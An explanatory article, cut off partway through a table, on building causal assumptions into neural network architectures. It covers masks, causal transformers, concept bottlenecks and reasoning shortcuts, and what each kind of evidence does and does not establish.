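# Building causal assumptions into neural network architectures, and what this licenses us to conclude

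## What does it mean to build causal assumptions into a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a fully connected network, the simplest design, every input can affect every output, and training alone determines which inputs matter. To build in causal assumptions, designers fix before training which parts of the network can affect which others, or by what formula, to match what they believe about causes and effects in the subject. For example, a network that forecasts recovery from an illness might have no connection from the patient's postcode to the forecast, because its designer thinks that postcodes do not affect recovery.

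Building causal assumptions into a neural network combines two fields that developed separately. Causal modelling goes back to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). In machine learning, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues attributed most of the field's successes up to then to large-scale pattern recognition in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Combining the two is an attempt to get more than patterns out of a network. Whether it succeeds depends on what one wants to conclude.

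### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a mechanism from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example with three recorded variables: whether a patient has hypertension, whether the patient takes a certain drug, and whether the patient survives. Physicians mostly give the drug to patients with hypertension, and the drug affects survival. The noise includes an unrecorded trait, natural resistance to the disease, which raises the chance of survival. In this population, only resistant patients develop hypertension.

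A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here the arrows run from hypertension to the drug, from the drug to survival, and from resistance to both hypertension and survival. Resistance is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. It influences who takes the drug through its effect on hypertension, so taking the drug would correlate with survival even if the drug did nothing.

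An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside while the other mechanisms stay as they are. If a health official orders everyone to take the drug, physicians' prescribing habits no longer affect who takes it, so the arrow from hypertension to the drug disappears. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case had some variable been different, such as whether a patient who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug.

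The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a causal hierarchy with three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. In the hospital case, each level has its own numbers.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many patients survive among those who take the drug, and among those who do not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if no one did? | 25% and 40% |
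| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have lived with the drug? | About 2% |

The drug looks good in the records because of who takes it. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Resistant patients make up 74% of those who take it but only a quarter of the population, so giving it to everyone yields a survival rate of 0.25. Untreated, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive, so withholding the drug from everyone yields 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. A network trained to forecast survival from the drug alone will be right on average as long as physicians keep prescribing the same way. But if it is used to decide whether to give everyone the drug, it will favor the drug, even though that lowers survival. A network that also receives hypertension can do better. If its forecasts are accurate, their average over all patients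 is 25% with the drug and 40% without it. These averages match the survival rates from treating everyone and treating no one because resistance affects prescribing only through hypertension, which is a fact about the causal graph.

No experiment can measure the 2% directly, because nobody can revive the dead and treat them. We calculate it from the full set of mechanisms, which we know only because the example is invented. In general, evidence from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every structural causal model.

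### Four ways to build the structure in

The most literal method is a mask, a fixed pattern of zeros in a weight matrix that removes chosen connections. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to MADE, a 2015 method by Germain and colleagues. A network with one hidden layer has two masks, and their product shows which outputs can depend on which inputs. A zero in the row for output *i* and the column for input *j* means that no path leads from that input to that output, whatever the weights. MADE can impose only an ordering, in which each output may depend on everything earlier in the list. If the order is hypertension, drug, survival, then the survival output can still depend directly on hypertension. A mask copied from the causal graph removes that connection, because the graph has no arrow from hypertension to survival.

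Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024), in *CaTs and DAGs*, carry this over to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They mask its attention step, which mixes information between variables, to follow the arrows of a graph. Engineers also call the attention in ordinary language models "causal", but that mask only stops each word from drawing on later words. Vowels et al. point out that this constraint on time order is weak and does not by itself support causal inference.

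A designer can also build several small networks, instead of pruning one large one, and limit the inputs to each. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (2019) uses one small network per variable and multiplies each candidate input by one or zero, so that only the variable's direct causes get through. Its method learns the graph during training, starting with a probability of one half for every possible arrow, rather than having the ones and zeros set by hand. In the hospital example, if resistance were recorded, the survival module would receive resistance and the drug variable, but nothing about prescribing. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the hope for "a modular structure that mirrors modularity that exists in the world". If physicians then change their habits, only the prescribing module needs new training.

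A concept bottleneck is a layer of named variables that all information must pass through to reach the output. For example, an image classifier might first predict an object's colour and shape, then use only those predictions to identify the object. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method. One function maps the input *x* to concept values *c*, and another computes the output *y* from *c* alone. Training penalises errors in both, so someone has to label the concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a language model built around such a layer. Because no list of concepts covers everything in a text or a picture, some generative versions add an unnamed channel for the remainder, with a penalty that encourages it to carry different information from the named one. With this channel, the output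 no longer depends only on the named variables.

All of these methods restrict which variables may interact. Vowels and colleagues call this a structural bias and distinguish it from a functional bias, which restricts the form a relationship can take. Fixing an equation or rule by hand is the strongest functional bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia models a gas grill in which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). A designer could write that product into a network as a fixed step and leave training to learn only how the flame cooks the meat. No setting of the weights could then produce a flame without ignition. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a similar method, a final layer that assigns zero probability to any output that would break a given rule. They distinguish such guarantees from softer methods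 that only penalise violations during training, which discourages violations but does not rule them out.

### Why designers do it

One motive for building in causal assumptions is to reduce the data a network needs. Schölkopf and colleagues reason that if a system's modules match physical mechanisms, most modules will carry over to a new task, so the system has to relearn only a few. Chiatti and colleagues cite evidence that systems with built-in knowledge are substantially more data-efficient than purely neural ones.

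Another benefit is better performance when conditions change. Training photographs tend to show cows on green pasture and camels on sand, so a network can score well by recognising the background and then fail on a camel in a grassy field. Vowels and colleagues note that a causal model that avoids this gives up some useful correlations and may predict less well while conditions stay the same. They add that the benefit depends on how closely the assumed graph matches the real process.

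Some designers mainly want a network whose internals people can read and correct. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a concept bottleneck, an expert who sees a wrong concept value can overwrite it and get a new output. This design may again reduce accuracy. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the concepts don't capture, although De Felice and colleagues report no loss of accuracy in their own tests. The same designs appeal to anyone who wants to control what may influence a decision. For example, a bank might want no path from an applicant's sex to the loan decision.

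These motives depend on different facts. Control depends on how the network is connected. Readability depends on the named parts representing what they are named after. Learning from less data and coping with change depend on the designer's assumptions about the world being correct.

### Influence, representation and world claims

An influence claim is about which parts of a network can affect which other parts, a representation claim is about what a part represents, and a world claim is about causes and effects outside the network. People easily mistake one for another because a single missing connection can suggest all three.

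Take a small network with two inputs, a doctor's notes and whether the patient takes the drug. The notes feed a unit that the designer has labelled "hypertension". That unit and the drug input together feed the output, a survival forecast. A mask removes the connection from the drug input to the unit. Someone looking at the diagram might come away believing that:

- changing the drug input cannot change the "hypertension" unit (influence);
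- the unit stands for the patient's hypertension (representation);
- the drug does not affect hypertension (world).

Suppose the mask is in place, but training rewards only accurate survival forecasts, and the unit ends up tracking the patient's age, which also appears in the notes. Suppose also that the drug does lower blood pressure. Then the influence claim is true and the other two are false.

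If we now remove the mask and train the unit to match blood-pressure readings taken after the treatment, its output depends on the drug input, as it should, and matches the readings. The representation claim is now true, but the influence claim is false. The world claim is also false, because the drug still affects blood pressure.

If we switch to a drug that has no effect on blood pressure and again train the network on survival alone, this time without the mask, the unit comes to represent some blend of age and treatment. Only the claim about the world is then true, and it is true regardless of the network.

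Published designs have the same gaps. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that a unit can predict its concept well and still encode other things, which undermines a representation claim even when the wiring is exactly as drawn. De Felice and colleagues show how the world claim can fail by itself. Standard concept bottlenecks treat every concept as a direct cause of the output. A model that bases a lung cancer diagnosis on "smoker" and "cough" can therefore be read as implying that suppressing a cough would lower the risk of cancer. The "cough" unit may represent coughing well, and it does affect the diagnosis, but coughing doesn't cause the disease.

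World models, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action, often have a separate input for the action. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) allows that input to be treated as a do() when the actions in the data were random or, more generally, when no unmeasured common cause links action and outcome once the state is known, provided some standard technical conditions also hold. Otherwise the forecast is only predictive. The hospital records meet the common-cause condition if the state includes hypertension, because resistance affects prescribing only through hypertension. If the state omits hypertension, they don't meet it, and a separate input for the drug would not change that.

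### What evidence at each level licenses

Evidence about which claims are true of a network often fits several explanations equally well, and these explanations form an equivalence class. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value, or one up to a named ambiguity.

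Some ambiguities about what a model's slots represent are harmless. Kori and Russo imagine a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Two models of the scene can store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions, as long as the swap is carried through the whole model. It is worse if each slot mixes the two blocks' positions and the data fit just as well, because then neither slot has a meaning of its own. Determining whether data can rule out such mixtures requires proofs about hidden variables.

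Joshi and colleagues apply the causal hierarchy to refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Their example concerns ordinary models, but a designer who built in a unit named "refuse" would face the same questions.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations at some layer (the numbers the layer computes for a prompt) predict refusal. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not establish that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode a confounder, some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

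To intervene on the layer, the researcher overwrites its activations with a chosen value, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares refusal rates. A difference shows experimentally that changing the layer's activations influences refusal under the test conditions. It does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might also produce refusals, and it gives no assurance about new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

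When a prompt has jailbroken the model, we can ask the counterfactual question of what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. A good answer holds for that one run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model of how the relevant variables work.

Counterfactual claims are easier to test on a network than on a patient, because anyone with access can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices, change one activation and look at the output. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider most counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable, and their view is reasonable for claims about concepts. "Had the model recognised the request as harmful" does not specify which activations to change or what to hold fixed, and rerunning the prompt does not settle either question.

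None of the three results amounts to a representation claim. An activation change that produces refusals might act through politeness, confusion, or several concepts at once. The results also don't establish effects outside the model, such as whether refusals prevent harm. Researchers often word such claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled terminology, including verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", than to unreliable findings.

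## What does the wiring guarantee by itself?

The strongest guarantee a network's wiring can give is that an input has no influence on an output. If no path of connections leads from an input A to an output Y, then changing A while holding the other inputs fixed cannot change Y. This holds for any weights, so it is true before and after training, and on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

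Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, turn this into a calculation. A path is a chain of weights, one per layer, from an input to an output. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from A to Y. If any weight is zero, the product is zero and the path carries no influence from A to Y. They then add up the products for all these paths. If the total is zero, Y does not depend on A.

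If no path runs from A to Y, A cannot affect Y, but an open path shows only that A may affect Y. Suppose A feeds two identical hidden units, and Y is the difference between their values. The two effects cancel, so Y never responds to A even though both paths are open. Training can also leave a permitted path unused. Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015) note in *MADE* that a missing connection looks the same as a connection to a unit whose value is zero.

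### Masks, layer by layer

Germain and colleagues remove at least one connection on every path from a forbidden input. In *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs*, Rahman (2026) states that, for a whole causal graph, the Boolean product of the layers' masks must equal the graph's matrix of arrows. An entry of this product is 1 if at least one path with no removed connections joins the two corresponding units, and 0 otherwise.

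Take the three recorded variables from the hospital example, in the order hypertension, drug, survival. Their arrows form a chain. The network has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, and each output forecasts its variable from that variable's direct causes. Hidden units 1 and 3 receive only hypertension, and unit 2 receives only the drug. The drug output may use units 1 and 3, and the survival output only unit 2. With receiving units as rows and sending units as columns, the second mask times the first is

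$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
\circ
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The bottom-left entry shows whether hypertension can reach the survival output. It is 0 because units 1 and 3, which carry hypertension, have no connection to survival, and unit 2, which is connected to survival, carries only the drug. The entry for hypertension and the drug output is 1, whereas ordinary multiplication would give 2, the number of separate routes between them. The top row is all zeros because no recorded variable causes hypertension, so the hypertension output can learn only a constant.

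*Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* automates the construction of the masks. Its method copies the non-empty rows of the graph's matrix into the first mask until the hidden layer is full, then opens every connection in the second mask that creates no forbidden path. The factorisation has to be exact, because even a small error can open a forbidden path. When designers know only the causal order, *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) leaves the zeros that the order doesn't imply to training, which may not produce them.

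Masks are easy to get wrong in deep networks. Vowels and colleagues describe a fully connected design, CFCN, in which they intend each output to depend only on its direct causes. The first mask is the graph's own matrix, and later masks add a diagonal of ones so that each variable's signal can also pass to its own unit in the next layer. These masks admit indirect causes too. On the hospital chain, hypertension enters the drug's hidden unit in the first layer, and that unit feeds the survival output in the second. The bottom row of the masks' product becomes (1 1 0), so survival can respond to hypertension. The problem doesn't show in Vowels and colleagues' own three-variable illustration because it includes a direct arrow from the first variable to the third. CFCN does guarantee that an output cannot respond to itself or to anything outside its direct and indirect causes.

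The same thing happens in normalizing flows, networks that convert simple random noise into realistic data through a series of reversible steps. *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow* (Zhou, Lu and Xu, 2024) gives the example of an admissions system in which gender and age affect a score, and the score alone determines the decision. Even if every step of a flow respects that causal graph, the whole flow can violate it, because one step can mix gender into the score's intermediate value and the next can pass that value to the decision. *You say Normalizing Flows I see Bayesian Networks* (2020) had already shown that stacking steps relaxes the independence assumptions built into each.

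One repair is to use a single masked step, as *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) does. Zhou and colleagues keep several steps but update the variables in causal order, one group at a time. *Graphical Residual Flows* (2022) labels every unit with a set of variables and keeps a connection only if the receiving unit's label contains every variable in the sending unit's label. In the hospital chain, the survival output would have the label {drug, survival}, so no unit with hypertension in its label could feed into it, even through many layers.

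### The causal transformer

The causal transformer, CaT, avoids the problem of depth differently. Each variable gets its own embedding (a list of numbers computed from that variable alone) and a separate working vector, which starts out with no information about the case. In the attention step, survival's working vector collects information from the embeddings of survival's direct causes, and the mask blocks the rest. The next block updates the working vector again, using the same original embeddings and never another variable's working vector. The drug's working vector may contain information about hypertension by then, but it isn't used to update survival's. Vowels and colleagues use this design to prove that each forecast depends only on direct causes.

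The proof assumes that blocked variables get an attention weight of exactly zero, but the formula printed in the paper doesn't ensure this. It multiplies the blocked scores by zero *before* the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and scales the results to add up to one. The exponential of zero is one, so blocked variables still get positive weights. If the drug has a score of 2 and the two blocked variables have 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so about a fifth of the attention goes to variables that the graph rules out. Standard code, such as a listing hosted by Mintlify, sets blocked scores to minus infinity instead, which makes their weights zero.

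The paper's results suggest that its code is better than its formula. In one simulation, a treatment affects an outcome directly and through an intermediate variable, with a total effect of 1.12. A fourth variable is a consequence of both treatment and outcome. If the outcome's own value had leaked into its forecast, the forecast would have been almost perfect, and with the true graph it was the worst of the lot:

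| Model | Mean squared error of the forecast | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| CaT, true graph | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| CaT, first false graph | 0.56 | 2.31 |
| CaT, second false graph | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Ordinary network, no graph | 0.56 | 2.33 |

Under the true graph, the forecast cannot use the fourth variable, which lowers accuracy because consequences are often good clues to their causes. The true graph also gives by far the best estimate of the effect, while both false graphs lead to errors larger than the effect itself. A mask enforces a false graph as strictly as a true one, so the missing-path guarantee does not help distinguish them. Forecast accuracy does not help either. Rahman likewise concludes, for networks of links that change over time, that accuracy alone does not reliably show that a model has learned the causal mechanism.

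### A stand-in for the missing input

Suppose a network has binary inputs A and B, and its output Y copies B and has no connection to A. In the population, B equals A in 90% of cases, whichever value A takes. Then Y equals 1 in 90% of cases with A = 1 and in 10% of cases with A = 0. Editing A in the file while leaving B alone still doesn't change Y, as the wiring guarantees, but anyone who knows A can guess Y correctly 90% of the time.

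What happens when someone changes A in the world, rather than in the file, depends on why A and B agree. If half of all cases have A = 1, the possibilities are:

| Why A and B agree | Y = 1 after do(A = 1) | Y = 1 after do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 90% | 10% |
| B causes A | 50% | 50% |
| A common cause affects both | 50% | 50% |

The network and its records are identical in all three rows. The guarantee covers changes to A with the other inputs held fixed. But if A causes B, changing A also changes B unless someone intervenes to hold B fixed.

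Lenders have this problem with protected characteristics. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose system has no data on skin colour but learns that people from one postcode often default. If postcode correlates with skin colour, the system can disadvantage a group it has no record of. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore considers simply deleting protected attributes from the inputs an ineffective way to pursue fairness. Checking features one by one may not be enough, because a combination of them, such as a browsing history, can reveal gender.

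Finding proxies takes data about people, which no wiring diagram contains. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, offers a test for single features in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. It measures proxy capacity, or how well a protected attribute can be recreated from a feature. The test looks for the value or range of the feature that most strongly indicates membership of a group, since one revealing value is enough for a model to treat some members differently. It then compares how common that value is inside and outside the group. For B = 1 in the example above, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. If the group is half the population, 90% of people with B = 1 belong to it. If the group is 3% of the population, the same ratio yields only 22%. A fixed cut-off on the percentage would miss proxies for small groups, so Sharma sets the cut-off on the ratio instead.

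### Routes outside the wiring

The guarantee covers a single pass through the network with its weights fixed, not training. If loan officers used to favour men, a network trained on their decisions will learn to rely on whatever inputs reproduce that pattern, even with no connection from sex to the output. Sharma also uses training to let the protected attribute influence decisions, but for the opposite purpose. A small model trained with the attribute learns to adjust a proxy feature so that it reveals less about the attribute. The attribute shapes this adjustment even though it is not an input when the lender makes a decision.

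Modules can also influence each other through shared weights. If two modules use the same layer, training one on A changes how the other handles B. But in any single pass, the second module's output still cannot depend on A.

A network's outputs can also return to it as inputs. CaT depends on this for its what-if estimates. To estimate how a change in hypertension would affect survival, a user sets hypertension, has the network forecast the drug, writes that forecast into the data, and then has the network forecast survival. The survival forecast can change even though no path inside the network connects hypertension to survival, and it should, because hypertension affects survival through the drug. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up over these steps. Loops through the environment also matter to designers who cut paths to change an agent's incentives, because the agent's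 actions affect its later inputs.

### Transparent about the model, silent about the world

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the concept bottleneck by letting named concepts depend on one another. An encoder turns an image into a separate list of numbers for each concept. The model then predicts each concept from its own list and from the concepts that have arrows into it. It learns the arrows during training, with a threshold that removes weak ones and a penalty on cycles. Training also uses the true labels of the other concepts instead of the predicted ones, partly to reduce leakage, which is information that a named variable carries beyond what its name covers.

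Dominici and colleagues call the result "causally transparent by design", meaning that the model's own decision process is transparent. In their example, a model infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts heart attacks from smoking. Its graph correctly describes how the model reaches its predictions, even though smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse.

The design was tested on four datasets: a synthetic one with four variables, artificial images of objects that vary in shape, colour and position, celebrity faces, and animal pictures for classification. Accuracy was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. Correcting wrong concept values by hand improved the predictions that depended on them. On the faces, seven corrections raised accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 points, while a standard concept bottleneck needed all its concepts corrected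 for a similar gain.

In another test, the researchers took pairs of concepts in which one affected the other, blocked every path between them by fixing the concepts in between, and measured how much of the effect remained. None remained in the new design on any dataset, compared with 98% to 100% in standard concept bottlenecks. The zero follows from the missing-path guarantee, so the test confirms that the software works as designed, but it is not evidence that the arrows match the world. A second version of the model, whose graph came from a separate causal discovery algorithm, also scored zero on the three datasets where the researchers could run it.

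The what-if answers also describe the model. When the model trained on faces was used to predict what would change if a certain person wore lipstick, it switched its labels to "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Wearing lipstick doesn't cause a person to have other makeup on, but the model had learned which labels go together in photographs of celebrities.

Even within the model, the graph does not show every dependency, because the encoder computes each concept's list of numbers from the whole image. If no path runs from "heavy makeup" to "attractive", overwriting the makeup label cannot change the attractiveness prediction, but the pixels that show makeup can still affect it through the list for "attractive". An auditor who wants to know whether makeup affects the prediction would have to change the picture as well as the label.

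## Do the named parts of a network come to mean what their names say?

A network computes the same outputs whether its designer calls a unit "hypertension" or "unit 7". The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this point about causal models in general in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a graph in the style of Judea Pearl, in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were replaced with random strings, the model would make the same calculations but look much harder to understand. To interpret it, someone would have to work out what each variable corresponds to in the world.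 A researcher who wants to know what a neuron responds to has the same task, and Wentworth thinks we are no better at it for causal models than for neural networks.

A commenter replying to the essay accepts the point about labels but considers the title too strong. If a causal model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the causal model is clearly easier to understand. If the causal model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is easy to understand. Someone still has to work out what the parameters of a compact model mean, but there are fewer of them.

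The named parts of a trained network have to get their meanings from the training data. The data may contain only the correct outputs, with a fixed rule connecting the named parts to the output, or they may also contain labels for the named parts. In either case, a part can end up representing something other than what it is named for.

### Correct outputs from wrong concepts

Suppose a car's software must decide from a dashboard camera whether to stop. A network called the concept extractor predicts whether the image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and a fixed rule stops the car if either is present. Engineers train the extractor using only the correct decisions as labels, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive.

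*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of concepts that still give correct outputs under a correct rule. The car would still stop exactly when it should if the extractor output "red light" whenever it detected a pedestrian or a red light, and never output "pedestrian".

The mistake doesn't affect the accuracy of the decisions or their compliance with the rule, but it matters when someone reads the concepts or uses them for something else. The software would report that it stopped for a red light when there was only a pedestrian ahead. Marconato and colleagues also imagine moving the extractor to an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with a pedestrian in the road. To catch the mistake beforehand, engineers could check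 the reports against a sample of labelled images, or use interchange interventions, which copy an internal state from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

### Counting the shortcuts

We can count the ways to get every decision right. We can write each scene as a pair, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", pedestrian first. The pair (0,0) means "go", and the other three pairs mean "stop". A concept map assigns to each true pair the pair that the extractor outputs.

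An extractor that sees the whole image can learn any such map. It must output (0,0) for an empty road with no red light, because no other pair means "go". For each of the three "stop" pairs, it can output any of the three without changing the decision. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

Now suppose there are two extractors, one given only the crossing and the other only the traffic light. Each can do four things with its single true value: copy it, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. This gives 16 combinations. On an empty road with no red light, both extractors must report 0. If a pedestrian then appears, the light extractor still reports 0, so the pedestrian extractor must report 1 to stop the car. By the same reasoning, the light extractor must report 1 when the light is red and the road is empty. Both extractors must therefore copy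 their values, which leaves only the correct map.

Giving each extractor only its own input does not always make its reports mean what their names say. Suppose a hall lamp is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). For each of the four pairs of switch positions, an extractor that sees both switches can report either of the two pairs that give the right output, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps work. If each extractor sees only its own switch, neither can always give the same report, because the output has to change whenever a switch does. Each must therefore copy its switch's position or flip it, and if one copies while the other flips, the output is always wrong. Two maps remain, one in which both extractors copy and one in which both flip, so that each reports "up" when its switch is down.

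| Rule | One extractor sees everything | Each extractor sees only its own part |
|---|---|---|
| OR (pedestrian or red light) | 27 | 1 |
| XOR (exactly one switch up) | 16 | 2 |

These numbers apply when the training data include all four combinations, so more data of the same kind would not reduce them. In the OR case, the missing path guarantees that the pedestrian extractor cannot respond to the traffic light, and correct outputs are then enough to establish what both extractors represent. They are not enough in the XOR case, even with the same wiring.

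For the general condition, let *β* be the rule and *α* a map from the true combination of concepts *g* to the reported one. The number of shortcuts is

$$
\#\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1
$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every map that the extractor can learn, and the 1 stands for the correct map. If the extractor can learn any map and the data include every combination, an output shared by *M* combinations multiplies the number of maps by $M^M$. The result is free of shortcuts only if no two combinations share an output. A yes-or-no decision has two outputs, while two binary concepts have four combinations, so no amount of data on such decisions can settle what the concepts mean to an unrestricted extractor.

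The number of maps that give the right decision every time grows quickly as concepts are added. Marconato and colleagues also describe a version of the driving task with a green light as a third concept, in which the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", so there are $7^7$, or 823,543, such maps.

The formula covers only deterministic maps, which always give the same report for the same true combination. A network can also divide probability among several reports, for example by assigning some to "pedestrian" and some to "red light". Marconato and colleagues review a theorem showing that, in the common probabilistic designs, such a network has the correct concepts if it fits the outputs perfectly and there are no deterministic shortcuts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, images that fully determine the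 concepts, and concepts that fully determine the output.

It is hard to say how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems, but Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmarks on which networks learned them under ordinary training.

### Causes and remedies

Marconato and colleagues name four reasons why the parts of a network may not come to mean what their names say: a rule that allows several explanations of the same output, training data that lack some combinations, an extractor flexible enough to learn the wrong map, and a training objective that rewards only correct outputs. Each can be addressed, though doing so has drawbacks.

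The most direct fix is to label the concepts in some images, which takes people's time. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study how many labels are necessary. In one of their examples, a network must match four kinds of image to the digits 0 to 3, given only that the first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments fit. Labelling the second image as a 1 makes the third a 2 and leaves two assignments (the paper counts four, which is right only if two images may share a digit). One more label determines the rest. In favourable cases like this one, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. In the worst case, someone has to label every ambiguous item.

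Another option is to train the same extractor on a second task. Suppose the car also has an emergency mode, set by a switch, in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. Now (1,0) and (1,1) are the only two combinations that require the same decision as each other in each mode, so the 27 maps shrink to four. In all four, the pedestrian report is correct, and the red-light report can be wrong only when there is also a pedestrian. This requires a second set of correct decisions that covers every combination.

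A repair that would otherwise work can fail if the training data lacks some combinations. Suppose the network has two separate extractors, as before, but pedestrians in the training footage cross only when the light is red. The pedestrian extractor could then always output 0 without causing a wrong decision on that footage. Two maps now fit the training data instead of one, and the map that always gives 0 for pedestrians fails when somebody steps out at a green light.

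Separate extractors also need inputs that come in separate pieces, such as pairs of handwritten digits. In a street scene, someone would first have to find the crossing and the traffic light. The assurance also weakens when the outputs are only nearly perfect. Marconato and colleagues give a bound for a single extractor that reads two concepts from separate pieces of the input. For rules such as addition, the concept error rate can be as high as roughly the square root of the output error rate, so if 1% of outputs are wrong, around 10% of the concepts could be wrong.

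Designers can also change the training objective, for example by requiring that a second network be able to rebuild the image from the reported concepts. Different scenes then need different reports, which reduces the 27 maps to the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 that are one-to-one. These six still include the swap of "pedestrian" and "red light", and the designers have another network to train. Designers can also smooth the concept predictions, though Marconato and colleagues note that this can prevent the network from reaching the best fit to the outputs. If none of this is practical, averaging several networks that have learned different shortcuts at least makes the problem visible, because the average's predictions are uncertain for the concepts on which the networks disagree. According to Marconato and colleagues, finding an effective remedy that does not require many labels is an open problem.

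Even finding out whether a rule has shortcuts can be difficult. A single alternative map proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but proving that there are none requires ruling out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. A simple check, that swapping two concepts never turns one valid assignment into another, is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if all we know about three symbols is that each is one more than the last, counting in a circle from 0 to 2, then (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all fit, so the rule has shortcuts even though no single swap turns one of these assignments into another. Takemura and colleagues nonetheless built a checker from an off-the-shelf logic solver and tested it on eight benchmark domains, so checking can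 still be practical for small rules. Their analysis is mainly about one-to-one assignments and requires an explicit rule.

Many networks learn the rule along with the concepts, which leaves still more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give the example of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Their hypothetical training data contains only pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A network can get all of these right by reducing each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second from the first. It fails on an even digit followed by an odd one, where it outputs −1 instead of 1.

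Because nobody named this network's concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues accept any reordering or relabelling of them, as long as the learned rule undoes it. A network that calls every 3 a 7 would pass if its rule treated 7 as 3. Even by this lenient standard, existing remedies often failed in their experiments, including when several were combined.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck normally avoids this kind of confusion by training each named unit on labels for its concept. Even an accurate unit can still leak information beyond its name. Suppose a bottleneck has to distinguish two equally common species of bird, and half of each species has black wings. A unit called "black wings" outputs these values:

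| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
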